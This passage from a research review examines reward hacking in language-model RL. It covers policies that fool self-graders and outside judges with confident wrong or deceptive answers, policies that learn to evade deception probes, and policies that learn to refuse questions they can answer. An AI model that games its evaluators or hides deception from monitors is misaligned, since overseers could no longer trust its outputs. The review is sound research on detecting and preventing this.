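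They also proved that, under their assumptions, training on this reward makes the harm from small errors grow linearly with response length instead of quadratically. The proof assumes the model learned from an expert whose writing was close to optimal for the true reward, a strong assumption for ordinary pretraining text. In their analysis, a second round would not help because the trained policy is already optimal for the reward one would extract from it.

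Longer experiments have found a decline in accuracy that a before-and-after comparison can miss. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) tested rewards based on the current policy's confidence, including its probabilities and the entropy of its next-token predictions. Accuracy against known answers consistently rose and then fell. When the decline began depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and tuning the training setup did not prevent it. Rewarding probability led to very short answers, while rewarding low entropy led to repetition.

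Results on programming are similar. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), response length collapsed around step 70 under confidence-based rewards, and performance on programming benchmarks declined as training continued. Unlike Li and colleagues' reward, these rewards change with the policy, so a policy can raise its score just by becoming more confident.

### Rewards from probes on activations

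A probe is a small classifier that predicts something, such as whether a claim is false, from a model's activations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own factual errors. When one probe flagged a claim as doubtful, the policy could keep it, retract it or correct it. Other probes then scored the retraction or correction. These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text.

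The labels for training the probes came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. The reward therefore used the policy's original features but another model's judgments.

Reward and quality did not visibly diverge. The share of errors that the policy corrected was still rising when training ended at step 360. The full system, which also flagged claims and chose the best of 32 responses, reduced false claims by 58%, although only 10 percentage points of this came from the policy making fewer errors in the first place. The policy made about as many factual claims per response as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it did not reduce errors by saying less.

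Gemini also provided the gold measure, using much the same prompts and tools as for the probes' labels. The researchers checked many of its verdicts by hand, but a consistent error by Gemini could still have affected both the reward and the evaluation. They also acknowledge that more training might teach the policy to fool the probes.

Prasad and colleagues chose the best of up to 256 responses, either with the probes or by asking Gemma to grade its own responses. At 256 responses (about 4.5 nats), the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often, which suggests that a model's hidden states can contain more usable information than its written judgments. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels and the prompted judge wasn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of reading activations.

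In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, against probes on four models of different sizes. The policy answered science questions, and each probe predicted whether an answer met a list of criteria. GPT-4o provided both the probes' training labels and the final scores.

| Model read by the probe | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers (macro-F1) | Policy's final score |
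|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

Every probe improved the policy from its starting value of 0.232. The 4-billion-parameter model is the most closely related to the policy, but training with its probe produced a worse policy than training with the probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Being closely related to the policy therefore gave no obvious advantage, although the models also differed in size.

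Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes scored too many of the policy's answers near the maximum, so the policy had little difference in reward to learn from. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that nearly equal rewards slow learning. The high scores could also mean that the larger probes overrated the answers, but it's impossible to tell from the final scores alone whether optimization made the overrating worse. In a blind check, members of the research team preferred the policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe to the original policy on 72 of 100 questions. This result supports a real improvement but isn't enough to rank the four probes.

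### When training changes what the reward reads

If a reward depends on the policy's current activations or probabilities, training can raise it in two ways. Average reward is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all responses, so for a small update its change is approximately

Σ [change in π(y)] · r(y) + Σ π(y) · [change in r(y)]

The first term comes from writing higher-scoring responses more often, and the second from raising the scores of responses whose text has not changed. Standard policy-gradient algorithms, including RLOO, follow only the first term because they treat each reward as a fixed number. They do not directly train the policy to alter its activations, but the activations can still change as a side effect.

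*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) tests this difference using the policy's confidence as the reward. Directly optimizing confidence improved accuracy at first, but the model then collapsed. A policy-gradient method remained stable. Later results from He and colleagues suggest that avoiding direct optimization may only delay the decline.

If the reward is computed from a frozen model, training the policy can't change how that model represents a given text, so the policy can exploit the reward only through the text it writes. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which rewards a policy for writing useful training problems, uses a probe on a frozen model for this reason. Best-of-n sampling also keeps the representations of a given text fixed, because it leaves the policy's weights unchanged. SWIFT, the method of *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient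 Best-of-N Sampling* (2025), uses a small reward model on hidden states to choose among the samples.

The effect of ordinary training on a probe varies widely. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which reinforcement learning changed a probe's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) by at most 0.002. But the models' activations had hardly changed, so the test does not show that probes survive larger changes. In the R2M experiments, by contrast, the hidden states for the same response differed significantly between stages of training.

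Training against a probe can also teach a policy to evade it. In the coding experiments of *The Obfuscation Atlas*, some models trained against a deception detector stayed honest, while others learned to hide their deception from it. *The Probe Went Silent*, a blog post by bigsnarfdude (2026), highlights another result from the same work. After ordinary reinforcement learning on a coding task, with no detector used in training, the AUC of deception probes on other kinds of text fell from 0.991 to 0.376, which is worse than guessing.

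Prasad and colleagues saw no such failure. When they selected the best of 32 responses, their reward probes worked about equally well on the trained policy's activations and on the original model's. They ran this check only once, on the task they had built the probes for, whereas the deception probes failed on text outside the training task.

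## A policy graded by itself and by other models on school mathematics

The simplest way to use a policy's own judgment as a reward is to ask the policy whether its answer is right. On school mathematics, a policy trained this way at first improved almost as much as one trained on the correct answers, but with much longer training it learned to write wrong answers that it graded highly. In a second experiment, a policy learned to accept its own wrong answers, and these answers also fooled a model from another developer. Much of what these policies exploited therefore seems to be a weakness that language models share.

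### The probability of "Yes" as a reward

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained the pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, whose answers are whole numbers. After the policy wrote a solution, a language model acting as judge read the problem, the solution and the final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to "Yes":

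r = log p(Yes | problem, solution, question)

With several judges or questions, the reward is a weighted sum of such logarithms. The policy wrote six solutions to each problem, and training compared each solution's reward with the average of the six. The correct answers did not affect this reward and were used only for the gold reward.

Because of the logarithm, the policy gains most by avoiding answers for which the judge gives "Yes" a very low probability. Raising that probability from 1% to 10% adds 2.3 to the reward, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds only 0.1.

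In the first experiment, the policy judged its own answers, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90% in a short training run. An otherwise identical policy, trained with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 otherwise, did about equally well. Some of the gain probably came from learning the required answer format, since the accuracy measure counted only answers in that format and the judge was told to mark a response incorrect if it could not find the answer.

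### Changing the judge

Rentschler and Roberts then kept the same policy and changed the judge. They compared a live judge, which shares the policy's changing weights, with frozen judges, whose weights stay fixed. The frozen judges were a copy of the starting policy and Llama 3.2, Mistral Nemo, SmolLM3, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The live and frozen Qwen3 judges gave similar results. Accuracy peaked and then declined under the SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 judges.

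This is at most weak evidence that a policy's own judgment is harder for it to exploit. Rentschler and Roberts single out only those two judges, so the other outside judges apparently lasted about as long as the policy's own. The judges also differed in size and ability. The accuracy curves are plotted against training time, not KL divergence, so some judges may have changed the policy faster.

They also kept a frozen Qwen3 judge and changed the policy, which affected accuracy more than changing the judge did. Because of the compute required, they did not test every policy with every judge. For Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, for example, they ran three of the four combinations and left out Llama graded by Llama. Without that run, nobody can tell whether the Qwen3 judge suits the Qwen3 policy in particular or is a good judge in general.

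### Longer training

When Rentschler and Roberts continued the self-grading run far past the point where accuracy levelled off, they saw overoptimization in the strict sense, with accuracy falling sharply while the reward kept rising.

The hacked solutions were formulaic and had little to do with the problem. In them, the policy assured the reader that its answer was correct or repeated it many times. In one, it gave the answer before doing any working and then made the arithmetic match. Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. If that explanation is right, the policy exploited the judge's tendency to approve answers too readily, which other models may share, rather than anything particular to its own idea of a correct solution.

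### Do the hacked answers fool other judges?

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* tests this by showing the answers to a judge that had no part in the training. Gemma-3-12B was both the policy and the judge used in training. In each round, it wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K problems and graded them without seeing the correct answers. A direct preference method then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The required format suppressed written reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers to exploit.

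The table shows results on 256 new problems, before and after training. A Qwen3-4B judge graded the answers from the first three runs.

| Run | Answers that Gemma accepted | Answers that were correct | Wrong answers that Qwen accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% → 81% | 24% → 23% | 35% → 62% |
| 2 | 66% → 86% | 24% → 23% | 35% → 64% |
| 3 | 65% → 60% | 24% → 23% | 35% → 31% |
| 4 | 65% → 82% | 24% → 25% | Not measured |
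| 5 | 65% → 64% | 24% → 24% | Not measured |

Gemma's acceptance rate rose in three of the five runs, which differed only in their random seed. In those three, the gap between acceptance and accuracy grew from 41 percentage points to between 56 and 63. Accuracy stayed flat throughout, so this was reward hacking without the initial improvement that overoptimization usually brings. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern with frozen judges from several families. Policies generally fooled less accurate judges more thoroughly.

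Qwen had no influence on the Gemma policy, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose by 27 and 29 percentage points in the two hacked runs it graded. The share Gemma accepted rose by 21 to 28 points in the hacked runs, so the increase was about as large for Qwen as for the grader the answers were optimized against. In the run where Gemma's acceptance of wrong answers did not rise, Qwen's did not rise either.

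This counts against the idea that the Gemma policy learned to write answers that fit only its own concept of a good solution, because a Qwen judge would then have been unlikely to accept more of them. The answers must have had features that both models associate with correctness. A reward model trained on labels from a different developer's model could therefore have the same weakness. This would fit the finding of Goel and colleagues that different models' mistakes overlap, and it may mean that two models trained on similar text end up with similar concepts.

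Transfer from Qwen to the other judges was less even. After a Qwen3-4B policy had trained on its own grades, Qwen's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91% and Gemma's from 76% to 92%, but Llama 3.1's rose only from 48% to 57%. Gemma's high starting rate left it little room to rise, which was not true of Llama. Some of what the policy learned may therefore have worked better on Qwen, or on models like it, than on judges in general.

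Some exploits work on only one judge, but they seem to be tied to particular questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* describes policies that learned to answer trivia questions or admit ignorance. On the training questions, a judge rewarded its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. The Gemma experiment measured transfer on new questions, where such exploits would mostly have disappeared, so it may understate how much a policy learns about its particular judge during training.

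*More Convincing, Not More Correct* also argues that policies are at risk mainly when they are often wrong, because the gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. That limit holds, but a policy that starts out accurate can still be at risk, because long training can lower its accuracy and make more hacking possible. The policy that Rentschler and Roberts trained was right more than 90% of the time before it collapsed. The short training runs in the Gemma experiment did not have this effect.

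### Why adding judges did not help

If outside judges also give hacked answers high scores, a panel of judges should offer little protection. Rentschler and Roberts tried a panel made up of the live policy and frozen Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo models. The reward was the average of the logarithms of the four judges' probabilities of "Yes". This rule is fairly strict, since a solution that gets 90% from three judges and 1% from the fourth earns −1.23, which is worse than the −0.69 it would earn if all four gave it 50%. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy had found formulas that most of the judges scored highly.

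A small example shows why. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts half of all the wrong answers. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer only 12.5% of the time. But they tend to be fooled by the same answers, so the true figure is

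(0.9³ + 0.1³)/2 ≈ 36.5%

If training makes every wrong answer convincing, the figure doubles to 73%, even though no judge has changed.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges unanimously accepted 55% of the Qwen policy's wrong answers after training. If the judges' mistakes were independent, their individual acceptance rates would imply 47%. All three judges newly accepted 255 wrong answers, 117 of which none of them had accepted before. Training a policy directly against the unanimous verdict raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, and that of a larger Qwen judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%.

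Judges can agree in rejecting a correct answer as well as in approving a wrong one. In the trivia experiment, a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The two policies trained on that vote refused to answer 85% and 95% of the new questions of this kind that they could previously answer.

The ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested did better because their reward models made different mistakes, whereas these judges share many of theirs.

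### A few correct answers

Showing the judge a small number of correct answers did help. Rentschler and Roberts repeated the long self-grading run but included the true answer in the judge's prompt for some problems, and the policy could not tell which. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the judge's prompts included the answer, and slipped slightly but did not collapse when 1% did.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples anchor the judge's notion of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also explain why so few are enough. Take a correct solution to which the judge gives a 90% chance of being right, and a persuasive wrong one to which it gives 99%. On the problems where the judge does not know the answer, the wrong solution earns 0.095 more. Now suppose that a judge who sees the true answer gives the correct solution 99% and the wrong one 0.01%. The wrong solution then earns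 9.2 less. If this happens on 1% of problems, the average gain and loss are

0.99 × 0.095 ≈ 0.094 and 0.01 × 9.2 ≈ 0.092

and persuasion barely pays. If the reward were the probability itself, the same numbers would give a gain of 0.089 and a loss of only 0.010. Rentschler and Roberts did not compare the two kinds of reward, so this explanation remains a guess.

Other experiments suggest that whether occasional checks work depends on which answers are checked. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on programming problems with a weak test that the policy could trick and a strong test that was impractical to run on every answer. Training started from a policy that already cheated on about a quarter of its answers. The researchers ran the strong test on about a third of the answers that had passed the weak one. When they chose those answers at random, cheating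 still accounted for 46% to 56% of answers late in training. When they started with the problems on which the fewest answers had passed, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps.

This is because training compares answers to the same problem. A cheating answer is reinforced most strongly when few others pass, so catching it there helps most. The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose four of 16 answers cheat and receive 3.5 each, while the other twelve fail and receive 0.5. The average is 1.25, so each cheating answer is 2.25 above it. If the four are caught and receive 0.5 like the other failures, all 16 rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If they receive −2.5 instead, the average becomes −0.25 and each cheating answer is 2.25 below it, so training discourages cheating as strongly as it would have encouraged it. With the milder penalty, checking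 the problems with the fewest passes worked no better than checking at random.

Rentschler and Roberts started with a policy that had not yet learned to cheat, and their reward penalizes a caught mistake very heavily. Both were advantages, so it is unclear whether 1% would correct a policy that had already learned to cheat.

A judge that sees the true answer must also be able to use it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. Although the judge had access to the true answer, the policy learned to fool it, and true reward collapsed. Penalizing large gradients prevented the collapse by steering training away from policies whose reward changes sharply with small changes in their weights.

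Knowing the correct answers to some problems also does not make the rewards on the rest much more useful. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on 1,000 mathematics problems with known answers, then added 3,000 with a reward based on the policy's own confidence. The added problems raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, but the gain was 3.2 points when training included only those on which the policy's progress resembled its progress on the problems with known answers.

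### Making the judge solve the problem first

One remedy, which requires no known correct answers, is to have the judge solve the problem before it grades. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a Qwen3-4B judge told to work out the problem itself still accepted 72% of the trained Qwen policy's wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first and the grade depended on whether that answer matched the policy's. The judge could see the policy's solution in both cases.

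The effect was as large on the Gemma policy's hacked answers. The Qwen judge had accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong ones, but it accepted only one or two out of 196 when it solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers. When three new runs used this check as the reward, it kept the acceptance rate almost equal to accuracy, but accuracy did not improve.

Part of the effect may come from longer reasoning, since the solving judge in the Gemma experiment could use up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256. The method also replaces the judge's opinion with an approximate answer key. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers if its mistakes are independent of the policy's.

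If a judge is bad at the task, its own solution is a poor reference for grading. On programming problems, where the judge chose the best of 16 programs, having it solve the problem first reduced the gap between acceptance and correctness rates from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

Shared misconceptions would be a greater problem when a policy grades itself, because a judge with the same misconception as the policy will reach the same wrong answer and accept it. These experiments hardly test that case, since the policy's mistakes probably came mostly from a format that gave it no room to reason, not from misconceptions. The Qwen policy got about 20% of the problems right in that format, although the same model could solve nearly all of them as a judge.

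### From prompted judges to trained reward models

A prompted judge and a trained reward model fail for partly different reasons. The judge's mistakes come from how a pretrained model responds to the question, not from having too few comparisons or noisy labels, because it has not been fitted to a set of comparisons. A reward model trained on that judge's labels would learn any mistakes that show up in the labelled responses. But its training data might not include the strange, confident solutions that appear only after the policy has trained for a long time, so it would have to extrapolate to score them. It could score them lower than the judge would, or overrate other responses that the judge would reject.

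Reward hacking is also easier to detect and fix in mathematics because each problem has one correct answer. Comparing solutions with that answer exposes hacking even if every model judge misses it, and a judge can check a solution by solving the problem itself. Requests for a short story or advice have no single correct answer to check against.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing reward models on open-ended tasks in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They had gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, score responses from 0 to 9, and fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges to predict those scores. The judges that predicted a score directly, without writing out any reasoning, work much like reward models. Every policy trained against them ended up hacking the reward, scoring high with the training judge while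 its score from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b score peaked higher and declined later, as Gao and colleagues found with larger reward models.

Judges that reasoned before scoring did not solve the problem, although the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. A Llama policy trained with such a judge stopped doing what users asked and learned to write deceptive responses that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. It also did very well on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The researchers discovered the failure only by reading the responses, because they had no known answers to check them against, as there are in GSM8K.

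## Judges from the policy's own model family and from other families

A judge that makes the same mistakes as a policy should be easier for that policy to fool than an equally capable judge from another developer. Wang's experiment, which trained Qwen policies against judges from three families, shows no clear sign of this. The judge that was hardest to fool was also a Qwen model, but it was the most accurate judge too, and the experiment had no policies from other families for comparison. Other research finds that related models share more mistakes than unrelated ones, but unrelated models still share so many that using a judge from another family may offer only modest protection.

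### How Wang measured judge hacking

Wang fine-tuned two base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, after which they solved 33% and 61% of held-out problems. Each then trained by reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty, against a frozen judge. As in the experiments of Rentschler and Roberts, the reward rose with the probability the judge gave to "Yes" when asked if the answer was correct. The judges were Qwen, Llama and OLMo models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wang tested 12 policy-judge pairs, with two to four runs each, and used these measures:

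- Judge AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, using the policy's answers from before training. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. Wang fixed each pair's threshold before training so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers.
- The fooled fraction is (FPR − FPR₀)/(1 − FPR₀), where FPR₀ is the rate before training. If the judge accepted 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, the fooled fraction is 0.5.
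- Onset is the first training step at which the fooled fraction reaches a set level, either 0.5 or 0.3, in two consecutive five-step windows.
- The plateau is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150.

No pair of policy and judge gained more than 4 percentage points in held-out accuracy, averaged over its runs, and weak judges caused large drops. By step 150, the smaller policy's accuracy had fallen from 33% to 9% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge and to 2% with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge. Most of the wrong answers that judges accepted were fluent solutions with a wrong plan or an arithmetic error. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution in which the policy added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41.

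To check whether the judges caused the flat accuracy, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges do seem to be the cause for that policy. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so it might not have improved much in 150 steps under any reward. This control had only two runs per policy.

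### Judge accuracy as a predictor

The more accurate a judge was at the start, the less the policy eventually fooled it. Across the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between starting AUC and plateau was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. That interval is too narrow because it was calculated as if the pairs were independent, but they share judges and policies. AUC was a less reliable predictor of how soon hacking began, with a correlation of 0.51 and an interval that included zero.

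The gap in ability between judge and policy may matter, rather than the judge's accuracy alone. Wang defined this gap as logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)]. The gap correlated with the plateau more weakly than AUC did (−0.30), but the data were insufficient to establish that AUC was the better predictor, because the two measures differ only in the policy's accuracy and there were only two policies. One planned comparison counts against the gap explanation. The smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger gap than the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter one, yet it reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner.

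Wang also considered eight candidates for a better predictor than AUC. The one selected had a rank correlation with the plateau of 0.95 in the first eight pairs, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then fixed the predictions before training against three new judges. AUC ranked all three correctly, but the selected measure put two of them in the wrong order. A random ranking of three judges is right one time in six, so this is little evidence for AUC. The selected measure's error does suggest that a predictor chosen on a few pairs may not carry over to new model families.

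### Comparing judge families

Wang trained the smaller policy against seven judges, listed here from most to least accurate.

| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at first | Onset at 0.3 (step) | Onset at 0.5 (step) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 49 | 192 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 17 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 23 | 44 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 17 | 25 | 0.85 |
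| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 19 | 39 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 13 | 19 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 14 | 19 | 0.98 |

Among the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the policy exploited the Qwen judge, which belongs to its own model family, the least. But the plateaus of these three judges also follow their AUCs, so the shared family may not explain the difference.

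Comparisons between judges with similar AUCs, however, suggest that the policy fools judges from its own family more easily. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge were almost equally accurate, but the policy fooled the Qwen judge sooner and more thoroughly. The smallest Qwen judge likewise did worse than the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge. With the larger policy, a small Qwen3 judge plateaued at 0.98 and a Llama judge at 0.80, though both had AUCs of about 0.70. Being related to the policy may not be the cause, because the OLMo judges, which are also unrelated to it, did about as badly as the Qwen judges. The Llama judges may instead be harder to fool than their AUCs suggest.

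The two 3-billion-parameter judges look like the clearest case against using a judge from the policy's own family, but the measure may explain part of the result. The policy took about 1.5 times as long to reach a fooled fraction of 0.5 with the Llama judge as with the Qwen judge (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1), even though the Qwen judge was more accurate. There was no clear difference at 0.3. The Llama judge accepted more wrong answers to begin with, so a fooled fraction of 0.5 means accepting 73% of wrong answers for the Llama judge but only 63% for the Qwen judge. The two may have reached the same absolute level of failure at about the same time. The Llama judge reached 65% of wrong answers accepted (a fooled fraction of 0.36) somewhere between steps 19 and 39, and the Qwen judge reached it (a fooled fraction of 0.52) shortly after step 26.

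Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less deeply, but how deeply it fooled judges of the same size varied widely between families. Wang treats the two 3-billion-parameter judges as having equivalent plateaus with the smaller policy, and does not claim that sharing a family with the policy helps or hurts. The judge's family may have influenced the policies' style, however. Policies trained against the smaller Llama judge often dropped the answer format they had learned and wrote "The answer is", as Llama models commonly do, while those trained against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge kept the original format.

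Testing whether a shared model family makes a judge harder to fool requires comparing policies from different families on the same judges, so more runs with Qwen policies would not be enough. Suppose a Llama policy were trained against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge. If it also reached plateaus of 0.37 and 0.67 respectively, the Qwen judge would be harder for both policies to fool. If the two figures were reversed, each judge would be harder to fool for the policy from its own family. Wang's results fit either outcome.

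Comparing judges with the same AUC removes part of the effect of sharing the policy's misconceptions. Wang measured AUC on the policy's own answers, so a judge that shares those misconceptions already has a lower AUC with that policy. The comparison therefore measures only the part of the effect that develops during training.

### Two policies under the same judges

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* comes closer, because it trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B policies against the same judges. One of the judges was a newer Qwen model, and none was a Llama model. In these trivia experiments, the policies earned 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know".

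The researchers selected questions about well-known people, places and works from the PopQA dataset. The table shows the results with each judge at its default threshold. The last two columns count the wrong answers that the judge rewarded and the policy adopted in place of its original answer.

| Judge | Qwen's wrong answers accepted before training | Llama's wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers Qwen adopted per 100 training questions | Wrong answers Llama adopted per 100 training questions |
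|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 33% | 49% | 19.4 | 9.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 36% | 55% | 19.3 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21% | 31% | 17.7 | 10.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 18% | 21% | 6.6 | 6.8 |

The Qwen judge showed no sign of special leniency toward the Qwen policy's mistakes. It accepted wrong answers from the Qwen policy about two thirds as often as from the Llama policy, and so did the unrelated Mistral and Gemma judges. After training, the Qwen policy had adopted twice as many rewarded wrong answers as the Llama policy under the Qwen judge, 2.6 times as many under Mistral and 1.7 times as many under Gemma. These results are evidence against a large family effect on short factual answers, but the evidence is limited because the Qwen judge belongs to a later generation than the Qwen policy and there was no Llama judge to test the reverse case.

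With stricter thresholds, the Qwen judge looked unusually harmful to the Qwen policy. The policy stopped answering 82% of the questions it could previously answer about capitals of former states under this judge, compared with 53% to 64% under the other three. The Llama policy stopped answering 98% of such questions under the Qwen judge and 89% to 94% under the others, but these figures had little room to rise. The Qwen judge had also rejected all 12 of the Qwen policy's correct training answers about such capitals, while the other judges had rejected 7 to 10.

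### Which of a judge's errors a policy inherits

The researchers measured how much of each kind of error the policies carried over to new questions by dividing the error's effect on those questions by its effect on training questions.

| Error in the reward | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepting wrong answers that all the judges accept | 26% |
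| Accepting wrong answers because they are long | 67% |
| Rejecting correct answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

The researchers deliberately built the last two errors into the reward. The first two came from real judges, and errors common to all the judges carried over about three times as much as those of a single judge. Much of the shared error came from the form of the answer and the type of question, which a policy can recognize without knowing whether an answer is right. Errors that only one judge makes, whether or not that judge is related to the policy, may therefore do less lasting harm than errors that most judges make.

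A few consistent errors by a judge can greatly change a policy's behaviour. The researchers copied a judge's rejections into a fixed reward and changed only the verdicts on 12 correct answers about capitals of former states. The Llama policy then refused 5% of new questions of this kind when the reward accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them. Policies trained with strict judges could still name the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama policies correctly answered 95% of the questions they had refused.

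The policies also refused more often than their judges' rejections warranted. Llama refused between 62% and 95% of the former capitals that its own strict judge would have accepted. Using a judge from another developer would often not have helped. When one strict judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases.

The researchers also tried labels from the policy itself. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question and treated an answer as correct if at least 20 samples agreed on it. Across six combinations of policy and dataset, this reward did about as well as the true answers, with an average difference of 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. The Qwen and Llama policies refused only 9% and 11% of the former capitals they knew, partly because the rule was more lenient than the strict judges. When all 32 samples had to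 agree, the figures rose to 24% and 59%.

The policy's own labels did clearly worse, by 3.4 points, in one of the six combinations. The Qwen policy in that combination was overconfident, and when 20 to 25 of its samples agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 47% of the time. A policy's own labels therefore worked well when agreement among its samples was a good sign of correctness.

### How many mistakes do related and unrelated models share?

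In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models on a public leaderboard, pairs of models did so 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random.

A regression estimates how much being related adds to two models' agreement on mistakes. For two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures, the predicted agreement is roughly 40%, which is 27 percentage points above chance. Sharing a company adds about 7 points and sharing an architecture about 8. On a second leaderboard with 71 models, sharing a company added only 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often. A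 capable judge from another company may therefore share more mistakes with a capable policy than a weaker judge from the same company would.

More recent models show the same pattern on a specialized subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

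Shared mistakes also affect how models grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models and compared the marks with a similarity score,

(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a score of 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

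The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge tended to mark it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models tend to resemble the judge and also deserve higher marks, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

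Similarity mattered for training labels too. When Goel and colleagues fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones, the strong models gained more on tasks where the two models made different mistakes. After controlling for the difference in accuracy, the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.35. This favours outside labels, which can contain knowledge the trained model lacks. But the results are correlational, and the experiments did not train a policy to produce high-scoring responses.

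### Self-preference and its effect in training

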